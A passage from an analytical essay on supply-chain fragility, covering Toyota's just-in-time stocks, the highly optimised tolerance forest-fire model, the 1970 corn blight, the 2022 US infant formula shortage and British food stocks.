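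Defenders of just-in-time see this kind of recovery as the point of the system. Baudin (2012) argues in *Just-in-time and disasters* that it protects a firm through vigilance instead of inventory. A refinery can keep a reserve of crude oil, but a manufacturer that uses thousands of different parts may fill its warehouses and still lack the one it needs. On this view, the manufacturer does better to watch deliveries closely and react fast, with help from suppliers who trust it. Small stocks also reveal faults sooner. If a machine starts making bad parts, workers at the next stage may not notice until they have used up the older ones, which takes about two days with a two-day stock but could let the factory make two months of scrap with a two-month stock.

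This is a good defence of just-in-time in ordinary years, and Ortiz's figures on volatility are consistent with it. It also helps to explain why Toyota recovered early. But a quick recovery shows resilience, and Toyota still lost 220,000 vehicles in a month. Renesas also received help because of close relationships between companies, which a firm can have while holding more stock. A firm that cuts its stock and presses its suppliers for lower prices can expect neither the buffer nor the help. Baudin concedes that very few companies have built such relationships.

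### Toyota's chip stocks in 2021

A year after the earthquake, Toyota's factories still received parts just in time. The company had considered holding more parts at its vehicle plants but found this neither cost-effective nor practical, WardsAuto reported. Instead, Toyota mapped its suppliers several levels down and looked for second and third sources of important parts. It put the results into a database called Rescue. A Toyota executive said the database cut the time needed to locate a supply problem from two weeks to 12 hours, according to Fortune (2021).

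Toyota also added stock, but only for selected parts. It had estimated that the disaster might affect supplies of more than 1,200 parts and materials, and it made 500 of them priorities. These included chips, because they take so long to make and deliver. According to Reuters' *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*, which relied on two Toyota engineers and two people at companies in the chip business, suppliers had to keep two to six months' worth of chips for Toyota, depending on how long a new order would take. Toyota's finance chief gave a lower range of one to four months, Supply Chain Dive reported. Toyota pays for the stock by returning part of the price cuts it demands from suppliers each year.

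Because suppliers hold these chips, much of the buffer may not appear in Toyota's own inventory figures, and a researcher comparing carmakers' inventory turnover could easily miss it. But Toyota's own stock also grew, and BloombergQuint reported that it had almost doubled since 2011.

A Toyota spokesman told Reuters that the plan was "a classic lean solution", since one purpose of low stocks is to reveal the most dangerous bottlenecks so that the company can deal with them. Suzanne de Treville, an operations researcher quoted by ASCM (2023), a professional association for supply-chain managers, is more willing to call such a buffer fat, and says that supply chains sometimes need it. If "lean" includes whatever stock turns out to be necessary, no shortage can count as evidence against lean production. Here "lean" means having small buffers, so Toyota became less lean in chips while remaining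 lean in most other things.

During the global chip shortage, Harman, which makes audio and display systems for cars, was running short of some chips by November 2020. Its agreement with Toyota obliged it to put Toyota first and secure enough chips for at least four months. By February 2021, Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and other carmakers had slowed or stopped some production. Toyota said that month that it expected no significant disruption, and it raised its profit forecast for the year by 54%. General Motors had cut 278,000 cars from its production by May, while Toyota's American factories ran at close to 90% of capacity through June, according to Fortune (2022).

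Toyota's stocks probably did much to help it avoid the shortage, but Reuters' sources thought its knowledge of chips had also helped. Toyota had designed and made some of its own chips for three decades, until 2019.

On 19 August, Toyota announced that it would make about 360,000 fewer vehicles in September than planned, a cut of 40%. It was the last major carmaker to reduce output because of the shortage, Malay Mail (2021) reported. The announcement came about nine months after Harman first ran short. Even the largest stock in the plan would not have lasted that long if deliveries had stopped completely, but chips were still arriving, though too slowly. With half the usual deliveries, for example, four months of stock would last eight months.

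Toyota's *Changes to Production Plans for September and October 2021* (2021) attributes the cuts mainly to the tighter supply of chips and the spread of COVID-19 in Southeast Asia, where several suppliers had reduced their operations. It therefore isn't clear that Toyota ran out of chips, since a shortage of other parts could have forced cuts even if it still had a large stock of them.

Toyota made 512,765 vehicles in September against a plan of 900,000, according to The Japan Times (2021). This one-month shortfall was larger than the company's total loss from the 2011 earthquake. Toyota expected to make up some of it, and lowered its production forecast for the financial year only from 9.3 million vehicles to 9 million. It left its operating profit forecast unchanged at 2.5 trillion yen.

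## Why a system tuned to expected hazards fails under unexpected ones

After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota added stock only for the parts it had most reason to fear losing. A firm with a limited budget for buffers can hardly do otherwise, but this leaves it least protected where it expects the least trouble. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle described this pattern mathematically and called it highly optimised tolerance. In *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999), they argued that when engineers or natural selection tune a system for high output despite known hazards, it copes very well with those hazards but badly with others, including small flaws in its own design.

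Their best-known example is a forest. A planter decides which squares of a large grid to plant with trees. Before the harvest, a spark lands on one square. If that square has a tree, the tree burns, along with every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The planter knows how likely the spark is to land on each square, perhaps from records of past fires, and wants as many trees as possible to survive on average. An empty square grows no timber, but an unbroken line of empty squares makes a firebreak that no fire can cross.

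Planting trees at random works badly. Manning, Carlson and Doyle explain in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that once randomly planted trees fill about 59% of a large grid, they form a connected cluster that stretches across it. Beyond that density, planting more trees mostly gives a fire more to burn. In a shorter paper, *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle had a computer plant a 32 by 32 grid one tree at a time, always choosing the square that raised the expected harvest most. On average, more than 90% of the squares still held a tree after the fire. The computer had planted solid blocks of trees separated by thin firebreaks, which were close together in the corner where sparks usually fell and far apart elsewhere. The paper's published version (2000) reports that even small amounts of design are enough to produce this kind of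 layout.

### How large each patch should be

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved the model by treating the forest as continuous land with a total area of 1. Firebreaks divide the land into patches, and a fire burns the whole patch where the spark lands. At any given place, *p* is the probability of a spark per unit of land, *s* is the area of the surrounding patch and *a* is the width of a firebreak.

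A spark burns an area *s*, so the expected loss per unit of land is *ps*. Firebreaks use up land too. A square patch has sides of length √*s* and shares each of its four firebreaks with a neighbour, so its own share has length 2√*s* and covers an area of 2*a*√*s*. Per unit of land, that comes to 2*a*/√*s*. Over the whole forest,

expected yield = 1 − ∫ *ps* d*A* − ∫ (2*a*/√*s*) d*A*

Larger patches mean larger fires but fewer firebreaks. The best patch size at each place makes *ps* + 2*a*/√*s* as small as possible. Differentiating with respect to *s* and setting the result to zero gives

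*p* − *a* *s*^(−3/2) = 0, so *s* = (*a*/*p*)^(2/3)

In *d* dimensions, Newman and colleagues obtain *s* = (*ag*/*p*)^(*d*/(*d*+1)), where *g* is about 1 and depends on the shape of the patches. Patch size is therefore proportional to *p*^(−*d*/(*d*+1)). In two dimensions, land where sparks are 1,000 times rarer gets patches 100 times larger, because 1,000^(2/3) is 100. Each large patch still burns a tenth as often as a small one, because it has 100 times as much land for sparks to hit but sparks are 1,000 times rarer there.

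### Why very large fires are fairly common

Suppose the sparks cluster around one point and thin out in every direction along a bell curve. The chance that a spark lands where the spark density is less than a thousandth of its peak is then exactly one in 1,000. Patches there are at least 100 times larger than at the centre, so one fire in 1,000 is at least 100 times the size of the smallest. By the same reasoning, one fire in a million is at least 10,000 times the size of the smallest, if the forest is big enough to hold such a patch.

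Sparks rarely land far from the centre. One in 1,000 lands more than 3.7 standard deviations away, and one in a million more than 5.3. The heavy tail of fire sizes comes instead from the planter, who builds fewer firebreaks where sparks are rare. This tail follows a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in size makes fires rarer by the same factor, here about 32.

Several other spark patterns give a similar tail, but Marković and Gros (2013) note in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* that there is no such tail if sparks fall evenly or only within a small area.

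### Two ways the best layout fails

In this example, a forest covers 10,000 km², its firebreaks are 6.3 metres wide, and sparks are 1,000 times more likely in its western half than in its eastern half. The formula gives 500 patches of 10 km² in the west and five of 1,000 km² in the east. The table compares this layout with one with equal patches, which would be best if sparks fell evenly. All areas are in km².

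| Layout | Land used for firebreaks | Average area burned, sparks as expected | Average area burned, sparks spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² patches in the west, 1,000 km² in the east | 22 | 11 | 505 |
| 16 km² patches throughout | 32 | 16 | 16 |

While sparks fall as expected, the tuned layout loses an average of 15 km² less forest than the equal one. Machine-learning researchers would call a change in where sparks fall distribution shift. If sparks begin to fall evenly, half of them land in the east, where each burns a tenth of the forest, and the tuned layout loses 479 km² more than the equal one. A planter choosing between the two should therefore choose equal patches if the chance of such a change seems higher than about 3%. Carlson and Doyle describe the same reversal, in which larger fires become more frequent than smaller ones when sparks fall evenly on a forest laid out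 for a bell curve.

A small flaw can also do a lot of damage. A single gap of a few metres in a firebreak between the two halves can let a fire that starts in one of the 10 km² patches spread into a 1,000 km² patch. About one spark in 500 lands in that small patch, so the gap raises the chance of losing a tenth of the forest from 0.1% to 0.3%. A randomly planted forest is much less sensitive to both kinds of change, but it produces much less timber.

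### The price of limiting large fires

So far the planter has tried only to maximise the average harvest. Newman and colleagues think this is a poor goal even if the firebreaks have no gaps and the sparks never change, because it leads to ruinous fires too often. They compare it to gambling, where a player who always maximises the expected return is certain to go broke eventually, while one who accepts a lower return can avoid ruin.

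Their alternative is constrained optimisation with limited deviations, or COLD, a name chosen to contrast with HOT, for highly optimised tolerance. The planter maximises the average of a utility function,

*u*(*s*) = (1 − *s*)^α ÷ α

where *s* is the share of the forest that burns. With α = 1 this is the same as maximising the harvest. Lower values of α give large fires more weight, and when α is below zero, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. With α = −3, for example, a fire that burns 90% of the forest counts about 2,700 times as much as one that burns 10%, instead of nine times as much. The total area of firebreaks stays fixed, so the planter has to move some of them from land where sparks are common to land where they are rare. Small fires follow much the same distribution as before, but large ones become far less frequent.

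On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with sparks distributed in a bell curve, Newman and colleagues found a mean yield of 0.904 at the plain optimum, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. Even α = −5 reduced the yield by less than 2%.

They also conjectured, without testing it, that smaller patches would limit the harm from gaps and from changes in the sparks. The two-halves forest supports the conjecture about changes in the sparks. Under the expected sparks, dividing the five eastern patches into 25 patches of 200 km² reduces the surviving forest by less than 2 km² on average, after accounting for both the extra firebreaks and the smaller fires. If the sparks are spread evenly instead, the division reduces the average area burned from 505 km² to 105 km². It is therefore worthwhile even if the chance of such a change is only 0.5%.

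These losses are small partly because the firebreaks take up so little land. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss "could certainly be larger" in other models, or where firebreaks take up more land. On their grid, a firebreak running right across the forest uses less than 1% of the squares. Manning and colleagues point out that this share shrinks towards zero as the grid grows, so on a huge grid the planter could prevent almost all fire damage while giving up almost none of the land, wherever the sparks fell. Real firebreaks also cost money to cut and maintain. A firm that wants a second source for a specialised part may have to pay for new tooling and months of testing, so it can't use 2% as an estimate of what robustness would cost.

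### From forests to supply chains

In a supply chain, a patch is all the production that stops when one supplier stops. A spark is whatever closes the supplier, and a firebreak is a buffer that keeps the stoppage from spreading, such as stock or a second source. The yield is the firm's output minus the cost of its buffers. A firm that follows the planter's rule might hold six weeks of parts from a supplier that often fails and two days of parts from one that never has. Its longest stoppages will then tend to begin with the supplier that had never failed before.

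The planter also knows *p* everywhere, which no firm does. If a firm estimates *p* from ten quiet years, it gets zero for every supplier that kept delivering. The formula then gives a patch of unlimited size, which in practice means no buffer at all.

Other parts of the comparison are less exact. A firebreak stops a fire however long it burns, but six weeks of stock only postpones the effects of a six-month closure. A second supplier is more like a firebreak, provided the same event doesn't close both. The model has only one spark, while the pandemic closed suppliers in many countries at once. The model also measures loss by the area burned, whereas a generator maker that runs out of a $5 bracket can lose far more than the bracket's value. Unlike trees, firms can react during a disruption, as the French importers did when they found new suppliers outside China.

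A version of the model without geography avoids some of these problems. In *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, Doyle and Carlson (2000) divided limited resources among different kinds of events, much as a firm divides its budget for buffers among possible disruptions. The best division again produced a system that was "robust, yet fragile".

The forest model probably differs most from a real supply chain in having a single planner who lays out the whole system. Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, divided a forest of 128 by 128 squares among different numbers of owners, from one to 16,384, who each cared only about their own trees. Owners of medium-sized plots left firebreaks around their own land to protect it from their neighbours' fires, even where lightning seldom struck. Forests with between 16 and 1,024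 owners therefore suffered much less than the single planner's forest when the researchers moved the lightning to a new place. With fewer than 256 owners, the whole forest also remained almost as valuable as under one planner in most settings.

But the large fires got larger as the number of owners rose, because each owner ignored the danger their trees posed to everyone else. With one owner per square and no cost of planting, nobody had a reason to leave a gap, and the forest's value fell to about zero. If firms behave like these owners, a supply chain of separate firms may be less narrowly tuned to the expected hazards than a planned one and still lose more to them.

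### What survives without the power law

Carlson and Doyle write that their forest model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". *Re-inventing Willis* calls it a toy model and derives its power law by combining two exponential relationships, as in an older model by the statistician Udny Yule.

If the sizes of real disruptions followed a power law, that would be weak evidence of optimisation, because other mechanisms also produce heavy tails. Marković and Gros review several of them. The best known is self-organised criticality, in which a system drifts, without any designer, into a state where a small event occasionally sets off a huge one. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) applies this idea to low inventories, and *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) adds that enough alternative suppliers can remove the fragile state.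 Power laws are also hard to recognise. Marković and Gros plot earthquakes, solar flares, American wildfires and internet file sizes, and none of them follows a power law across its whole range.

The model doesn't fit real forest fires well either. In the model, a fire ten times as large is about 32 times rarer, but in the wildfire data that Newman and colleagues cite, it is only about three times rarer. *Forest-Fire Model with Resistant Trees* (2011) mentions another set of fires whose sizes follow a lognormal curve, which is heavy-tailed but isn't a power law. Manning and colleagues show that a version of the model with discrete events and scarce resources matches wildfires, power cuts and web files, but they concede that they have no clear real example of the continuous version, which Newman and colleagues solved. When versions of a model predict such different slopes, a match between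 one of them and the data is weak evidence for the model.

A tuned layout can be fragile without a power law. Fires in the two-halves forest come in only two sizes, so there is no power law, yet the tuned layout still burns about 46 times as much when the sparks change. A layout becomes fragile when protection is limited, the planter expects some places to be more dangerous than others, and the firebreaks go where the danger seems greatest. Carlson and Doyle regard the power law as the least important feature of their systems.

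The same mechanism can operate in the immune system. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* models how, with age, cells adapted to past infections gradually replace cells that have not yet encountered one. The modelled immune system gets better at fighting common infections but worse at fighting rare ones because it becomes too specialised, even without any decay. This is also a model rather than a measurement, but it makes the forest result look less like an artefact of the forest model's grid and sparks.

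The forest model gives less support to the stronger claim in *Complexity and robustness* (2002) that specialised structure and robust yet fragile behaviour are "inevitably intertwined". With 200 km² patches in the east, the forest is still highly specialised, since its western patches are 20 times smaller, but it loses only about a fifth as much as the fully tuned forest when sparks fall evenly. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly back off from the peak yield in this way. The hard part for a firm is working out how much backing off would cost. The model can't be used to estimate this, because the yield lost by backing off in the forest depends on the assumed width of a firebreak.

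## Uniform crops, few plants and thin stocks in the food supply

When a country plants the same crop variety everywhere, a single disease can reach the whole crop. Food supplies can also become fragile when a few factories make nearly all of a product, or when shops hold so little stock that they can't do without the next delivery. These arrangements usually make food cheaper in ordinary years, but that saving has to be weighed against any losses they add in a bad one.

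### One crop variety or ten

Suppose every variety of a crop has a 2% chance of failing completely in any year. A country that plants only one variety loses 2% of its harvest on average. If it divides its land equally among ten varieties that fail independently of one another, it still loses 2% on average, but it almost never loses much at once. It loses half the harvest or more only if at least five varieties fail in the same year. With C(10, *k*) as the number of ways to pick *k* varieties out of ten, the chance of that is

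Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(10 − *k*), summed from *k* = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.00000074

or about one in 1.3 million.

| | One variety | Ten independent varieties |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of some loss in a year | 2% | 18% |
| Chance of losing at least half in a year | 2% | 0.00007% |
| Chance of ten years without any failure | 82% | 13% |

Average yield is the same for both plans, so it is no reason to prefer the mixture. When the varieties differ in yield, planting only the best one gives a higher average. If the best variety yields 100 and the other nine yield 95 each, the best one alone averages 98 after failures, and the mixture averages 93.6. A country that could import grain or had plenty in store might sensibly accept the risk for the extra 4.4. Another country might face famine after a single failed harvest, but the single variety would still have the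 higher average yield there.

Also measuring how much the harvest varies from year to year would reveal the risk of growing a single variety, but only in the long run. The standard deviation of the harvest is 14% with one variety and 4.4% with ten. Ten years of measurements will probably mislead, as ten quiet years misled the factory manager. Over that period, the single variety has an 82% chance of never failing, while the mixture has an 87% chance of at least one partial failure, so the uniform crop will usually seem both more productive and safer.

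The mixture's advantage depends heavily on the varieties failing independently. If each still has a 2% risk, but 0.1 percentage points of it come from a weakness all ten share, the chance of losing at least half the harvest rises to about one in 1,000, more than 1,000 times what it was. Varieties with a common weakness can fail together, as American corn varieties did in 1970.

### The corn blight of 1970

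In 1970, most American farmers planted hybrid corn, which seed companies make by crossing two inbred lines. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* (Curry, 2022) describes how hybrids took over nearly all of the Corn Belt by the end of the 1930s and nearly all American corn by 1960. Yields per acre more than doubled in that time, and breeding accounts for about half of the increase. The seeds of a hybrid plant seldom do as well as their parent, so every year farmers buy new seed and the companies have to repeat the cross.

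A corn plant makes pollen in the tassel at its top and seeds in the ears further down. To stop the seed-bearing line from pollinating itself, seed companies paid workers to pull off its tassels by hand. Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made this work unnecessary because a gene in its mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy, prevents the plant from producing working pollen. Seed companies used it widely from the early 1960s to save money, and Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* puts its share of the 1970 crop at 85 to 90%.

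Curry notes that the only advantage of this male sterility was that it made seed cheaper to produce. Hybrid seed that companies made by removing tassels would have given farmers the same gain in yield. The measure that favoured the shared gene was therefore the cost of seed, much more than average yield.

The gene also made corn unusually susceptible to race T, a new form of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Until 1969 the blight had been a minor disease in the United States. Between February and June 1970, race T spread through Florida and the other south-eastern states. Moist winds then carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Bauer writes that in favourable weather it could kill a susceptible plant in 10 to 14 days.

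The blight and a drought together left the national harvest about 700 million bushels, or 15%, below the July forecast of 4.8 billion. It is hard to say how much of this loss the blight caused, because the drought lowered yields in the western Corn Belt but also held back the fungus there. *Crop Genetic Vulnerability 35 Years after T-Cytoplasm*, by breeders at the seed company Pioneer (Smith, Bubeck and Jones), reports that yields fell by half in some states and that losses would have been much worse without the dry weather. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the cost at $1 billion.

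Most of the inbred lines that seed companies used to breed corn hybrids carried the same cytoplasm. Farmers would have had trouble seeing this danger because the hybrids differed in other genes. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes the plant pathologist Art Hooker, who wrote in the spring of 1970 that the use of many inbred lines gave the hybrids some genetic variability. That variability was limited, however, since hybrids grown on at least 71% of American corn land in 1969 drew on six inbred lines, according to the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993).

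The recovery was quick. Seed companies grew resistant seed over the winter in places such as Hawaii and Mexico, but by spring they had only enough for about 23% of the crop, according to a chapter by Jack Doyle reprinted in Webgrower's *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (2001). Much of it went to the South to try to stop the fungus from spreading north. Farmers in states that had escaped the worst of the blight got more of the susceptible seed.

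In 1971 American corn yields were the highest on record. The resistant seed helped, but Bauer considers the weather the most important reason. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant ten days to two weeks early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August then slowed the fungus. In late August about 55% of the Corn Belt's acreage had slight or mild infection and only about 5% had severe infection. A wetter summer might have brought a second bad harvest, so the record yield is poor evidence that the seed industry could have recovered within a year regardless of the weather. The industry did at least have an older method to fall back on, and companies returned to pulling off tassels after the epidemic.

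### Bad luck or a foreseeable mistake

The National Academy of Sciences investigated why nobody had foreseen the epidemic and published *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* in 1972. It concluded, in Smith and colleagues' summary, that genetic uniformity is the basis of vulnerability to epidemics. It also found that corn was not the most uniform crop. Two varieties covered 96% of the land planted with peas, nine covered 95% of peanut land, and four covered 72% of potato land.

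The National Research Council later qualified this conclusion. Uniformity doesn't make a crop vulnerable unless the plants share a weakness, and plants that differ in most respects can still share one. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, yet a fungus destroyed nearly all of them. A count of varieties is therefore a flawed proxy for safety. The council reports that plant breeders disagreed on this point. Duvick found that by 1981 seed companies had replaced most of the leading varieties of 1969, and argued that diversity had increased. Smith replied that many of the newer varieties had the same ancestors. By 1993 the Department of Agriculture no longer recorded how much land each variety covered, so officials couldn't repeat even the crude comparison of 1972.

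*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* defends the breeders, arguing that the epidemic was an unlucky result of an advance meant to make seed production more efficient. It puts the loss at about 16% of the crop, or $8 billion in current terms. It also argues that textbooks have been wrong to present the epidemic as a catastrophic error, and that the fast, careful work of the public scientists who ended it within a single season deserves more attention.

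How convincing this defence is depends on when companies could have known of the risk. Bauer supports it, writing that nobody knew of the susceptibility when breeders first put the cytoplasm into hybrids. But Bruns dates the discovery of the new race to 1961, in the Philippines, eight years before it appeared in the Corn Belt. There was also a warning from a different disease, yellow leaf blight. The University of Wisconsin's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes an experiment in which two plant scientists grew inbred corn with and without the Texas cytoplasm, otherwise genetically identical. Only the plants with the cytoplasm were susceptible. Adopting the gene looks like a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Putting it into nearly nine tenths of the crop is harder to excuse, because the companies could see that they were relying on one gene without knowing which disease would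 come.

The companies could also have kept much of the saving at less risk. If only half the crop had carried the gene, and losses had been in proportion, the harvest would have fallen by about 9% instead of 15%. The loss might have been smaller still, because the spores would have landed on fewer plants that could spread them. The companies would, however, have had to pay workers to remove tassels for the other half.

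Farmers lost the corn, while the seed companies got the immediate saving. Competition may have led the companies to pass some of it on as cheaper seed. A group of Iowa farmers evidently thought this did not make up for the loss. They brought a class action against some sixty companies, alleging that the companies had known of the danger before selling the seed. To the extent that the companies expected others to bear the loss, the harm was an externality, and even perfect knowledge of the risk might not have changed their choice.

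### Baby formula from a few factories

In February 2022 Abbott, one of the largest American makers of infant formula, recalled products from its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, because of possible bacterial contamination. The plant stopped production and reopened about four months after the scare, according to Just Food's *FTC urges regulators to boost competition in US infant formula market*. The data firm Datasembly estimated that 43% of formula products were out of stock nationwide in early May.

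A hygiene problem at one plant could cause a national shortage of infant formula because so few companies make it. Daily Intake's *FTC Releases Report on Infant Formula Market* (2024) lists Abbott, Mead Johnson, Perrigo and Nestlé as the main makers over several decades. Food Politics, a website by the nutritionist Marion Nestle, puts the market share of Nestlé's Gerber brand at 18% and that of Perrigo, which makes store brands, at 13%. Perrigo has since bought the American and Canadian rights to Gerber's Good Start formula from Nestlé, so there are now fewer large makers.

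The federal government buys much of this formula through WIC, a nutrition programme for women, infants and children on low incomes. *WIC Infant Formula* (2025), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes how manufacturers bid for each state's business by offering a rebate on every can. The manufacturer with the lowest price after the rebate becomes the only supplier of formula to WIC families in that state.

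The bidding gets very low prices. In 2018 states received $1.72 billion in rebates on $2.23 billion of formula, according to the food and farming news organisation FERN. They paid about $510 million, or 23% of the retail price. Makers accept these prices, which are sometimes below cost, because a WIC contract also brings them other customers. Families in the programme buy more than half of all formula, and the contract holder comes to dominate sales to everyone else in the state too. On average it ends up with 84% of the state's market.

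The bid includes no information about reliability, so a maker with three modern plants that includes the cost of its spare capacity in its price will tend to lose to a maker with one ageing plant. The Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, studied the market after the shortage and concluded that the contracts are cost-effective but "may make the U.S. infant formula market more fragile". It also concluded that concentration within states can leave them extremely vulnerable to supply disruptions.

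This fragility depends partly on where a shortage falls. Suppose three makers of equal size each hold the contracts for a third of the country, and each has 84% of formula sales in its own states and 8% in the others. If one closes, its own states lose 84% of their formula and the rest lose 8%. The national loss is a third, the same as if the makers had shared every state equally, but then every state would have lost a third. As with the crop varieties, the average doesn't distinguish a moderate loss everywhere from a severe loss in some places.

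### Contracts, regulation and tariffs

The same example shows that exclusive contracts can't fully explain why the country has so few makers. Ten companies could in principle hold the contracts for five states each, with 84% of sales in every state. GAO found large increases in market share for the winners, which is strong evidence that the contracts cause concentration within states, but the contracts' effect on the number of makers nationally is less certain.

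The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the contracts reduced this number too, because only very large producers could afford the discounts that states demanded, and that the resulting concentration made the crisis deeper and longer. Dairy Business MEA's *FTC urges regulatory action to enhance competition in US infant formula market* (2024) reports that companies and others who wrote to the FTC also blamed regulation. They said that the Food and Drug Administration's requirements for infant formula raise manufacturing costs and may discourage firms from entering the market or expanding. These rules exist to protect babies from contamination, which is what closed the Sturgis plant, so relaxing them would weaken that protection.

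Tariffs protect the same companies from foreign competition. The United States normally charges 17.5% on much of the formula it imports. During the shortage, the government let in some foreign brands under looser rules, and Congress suspended the tariffs for the rest of 2022. This suggests that the usual rules and the tariffs had both been keeping out formula that could have helped.

The causes reinforce one another, so giving each a percentage would be false precision. Even without tariffs, a foreign maker would be competing for only about a sixth of sales in a typical state unless it won the WIC contract, and it would have to satisfy the regulator before it could bid. Low-price contracts best explain why one brand dominates each state, while regulation and tariffs do more to explain why other makers couldn't quickly fill the gap. Seeking low cost through WIC was therefore a major cause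 of the fragility, but a government that kept the contracts and opened its borders to imports might have had a much milder shortage.

Low prices for WIC are also a real benefit. The programme served more than 6 million people a month in 2023, and rebates saved it $1.72 billion on formula in 2018. The cost to other families appears small, since GAO found that the contracts raise retail prices only modestly. GAO also considered letting each state contract with several makers, which could soften disruptions. But states would have more contracts to manage, and makers would probably offer smaller rebates if they no longer got the whole market. A one-tenth cut in rebates, for example, would cost the programme about $170 million a year.

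A second contract would not by itself increase the supply of formula. In the example with three makers, splitting each state's supply equally among them reduces the worst local loss from 84% to a third, but the country still loses a third of its supply. Replacing that would take spare capacity, larger stocks or imports. Babies who need specialist formula are more vulnerable to a shortage, because few companies make it and ordinary formula can't replace it.

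### Thin stocks in British food shops

British food shops rely on frequent deliveries from a small number of warehouses. The National Preparedness Commission, an independent group of experts on planning for national crises, published *Just in Case* (Lang, Neumann and So, 2025), a study of how the country would feed itself in an emergency. According to e-mc2.gr's *UK must stockpile food in readiness for climate shocks or war*, the study found that 131 distribution centres supply Britain's 12,284 supermarkets, and called them a "sitting duck" for attacks by drones or hackers. The study calls for a move away from just-in-time supply. Tim Lang, a professor emeritus of food policy at City St George's, University of London, later told a farmers' conference that a long focus on efficiency had left British food chains unable to withstand shocks, Fruitnet (2026) reported.

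Each centre serves about 94 supermarkets on average. Sharing a reserve reduces the spare stock they need, because on a given day some shops sell more milk than usual and others sell less. If demand varies independently from shop to shop, the shared reserve needs to grow only with the square root of the number of shops. Ninety-four shops that each keep one pallet in reserve hold 94 pallets, but a shared centre can give the same protection with about ten. The food is also fresher, because less of it sits in storage.

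The centre therefore makes the shops more robust to ordinary swings in demand with a tenth of the reserve. But if the centre itself closes, all 94 shops lose their deliveries together, and the other 84 pallets that might have kept them supplied for a while don't exist. The same arrangement produces both the saving and the fragility, even if no manager makes a mistake or cheats on a target.

Losing a single centre would still affect less than 1% of supermarkets, and neighbouring centres could probably take over some of the deliveries. Having 131 centres is alarming only if one event can close many of them at once. A power cut could do this, and so could an attack on software that a large chain uses in all its warehouses. The number of separate computer systems may matter more in such an attack than the number of buildings.

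The sensible amount of stock also varies by food. Under the newsvendor rule, a shop that earns 30p on each lettuce it sells and loses 70p on each one it throws away should stock enough to meet all demand on only 30% of days. If it earns 30p on a tin of beans and spends 1p to keep an unsold tin until the next delivery, the figure is 97%. Empty lettuce shelves at closing time are therefore poor evidence that a retailer is reckless. A country that wanted a buffer for emergencies would hold tins, grain and other food that keeps.

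Customers can also empty a shop when nothing is wrong with its supply. Suppose a shop has four days' worth of rice and receives one more day's worth every morning. If worried customers start buying twice as much as usual, the rice runs out in four days even though every delivery arrives on time. Households with a week's food at home would have less reason to buy extra, but retailers' accounts don't include that food. *Just in Case* considers what the public can do as well as what companies and ministers can do.

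Lang is more careful about the risk than the phrase "sitting duck" suggests. When a UK parliamentary committee asked him in 2026 how resilient supply chains are, he said it depends on the risk and on the food. His report covers about 15 risks, from cut undersea cables to slower and less dramatic ones. The count of distribution centres measures how exposed Britain is, but not how many meals people would miss in an attack. The case for larger stocks in Britain therefore rests on judgements about events that have not yet happened. This makes it weaker than the evidence from corn or formula, though for rare shocks such judgements may be all that a government can get in time.

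### How trade pools bad harvests

One response to thin stocks is to grow more food at home. That reduces a country's exposure to foreign wars and blocked ports, but leaves it more exposed to its own weather. Suppose ten countries have equal average harvests, each with a standard deviation of 15%. If the harvests vary independently and the countries trade freely, they share a combined harvest with a standard deviation of 4.7%. Neighbouring countries often have hot years at the same time, so their harvests may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.2 between each pair of countries, the combined standard deviation is 7.9%, about half of what each would face alone.

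The 1970 corn blight is a real example from within one country, where no border could stop the grain. Some southern states lost more than half of their corn, but northern states had above-normal yields, as Hooker pointed out two years later, and the national harvest fell by only about 15%. A southern livestock farmer who could buy feed only from local fields would have had a far worse year than one who could buy from Minnesota. The government also had grain reserves, which the agriculture secretary opened in August to calm the markets. In early September he told President Nixon that there was ample feed to last well into the next harvest.

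The uniform crop caused a large loss, but the size of the market kept that loss from becoming a catastrophe for any one state's food supply. The same market had helped make the crop uniform, because seed companies sold similar hybrids across the country. Corn might have been more varied if the market had been split into isolated regions, but each region would then have had to survive its own crop failures without supplies from the others.

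Specialised farming has also produced far more food. The National Research Council reports that studies of four major American crops attribute about half of the growth in yields over 30 to 50 years to better varieties. Except in extreme environments, newer corn hybrids yield more than older ones in both good and bad conditions, because breeders have given them stronger roots and more resistance to drought, heat and common pests. Farmers are therefore better protected against the known hazards that come up most years, a benefit that critics overlook if they count only the losses of 1970.

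The gain is large compared with the loss. If corn yields double and then fall by 15% in one year, farmers still harvest 70% more that year than they did before yields doubled. But farmers would have had most of that gain without the Texas cytoplasm, so it justifies using hybrids, not giving nearly all of them the same weakness.

The formula shortage supports the case for trade more directly. American parents could not easily buy foreign brands, although factories abroad were making formula throughout. A low-cost contract and a trade barrier together made the supply fragile, and freer trade would have acted as a buffer.

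### Fertiliser and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

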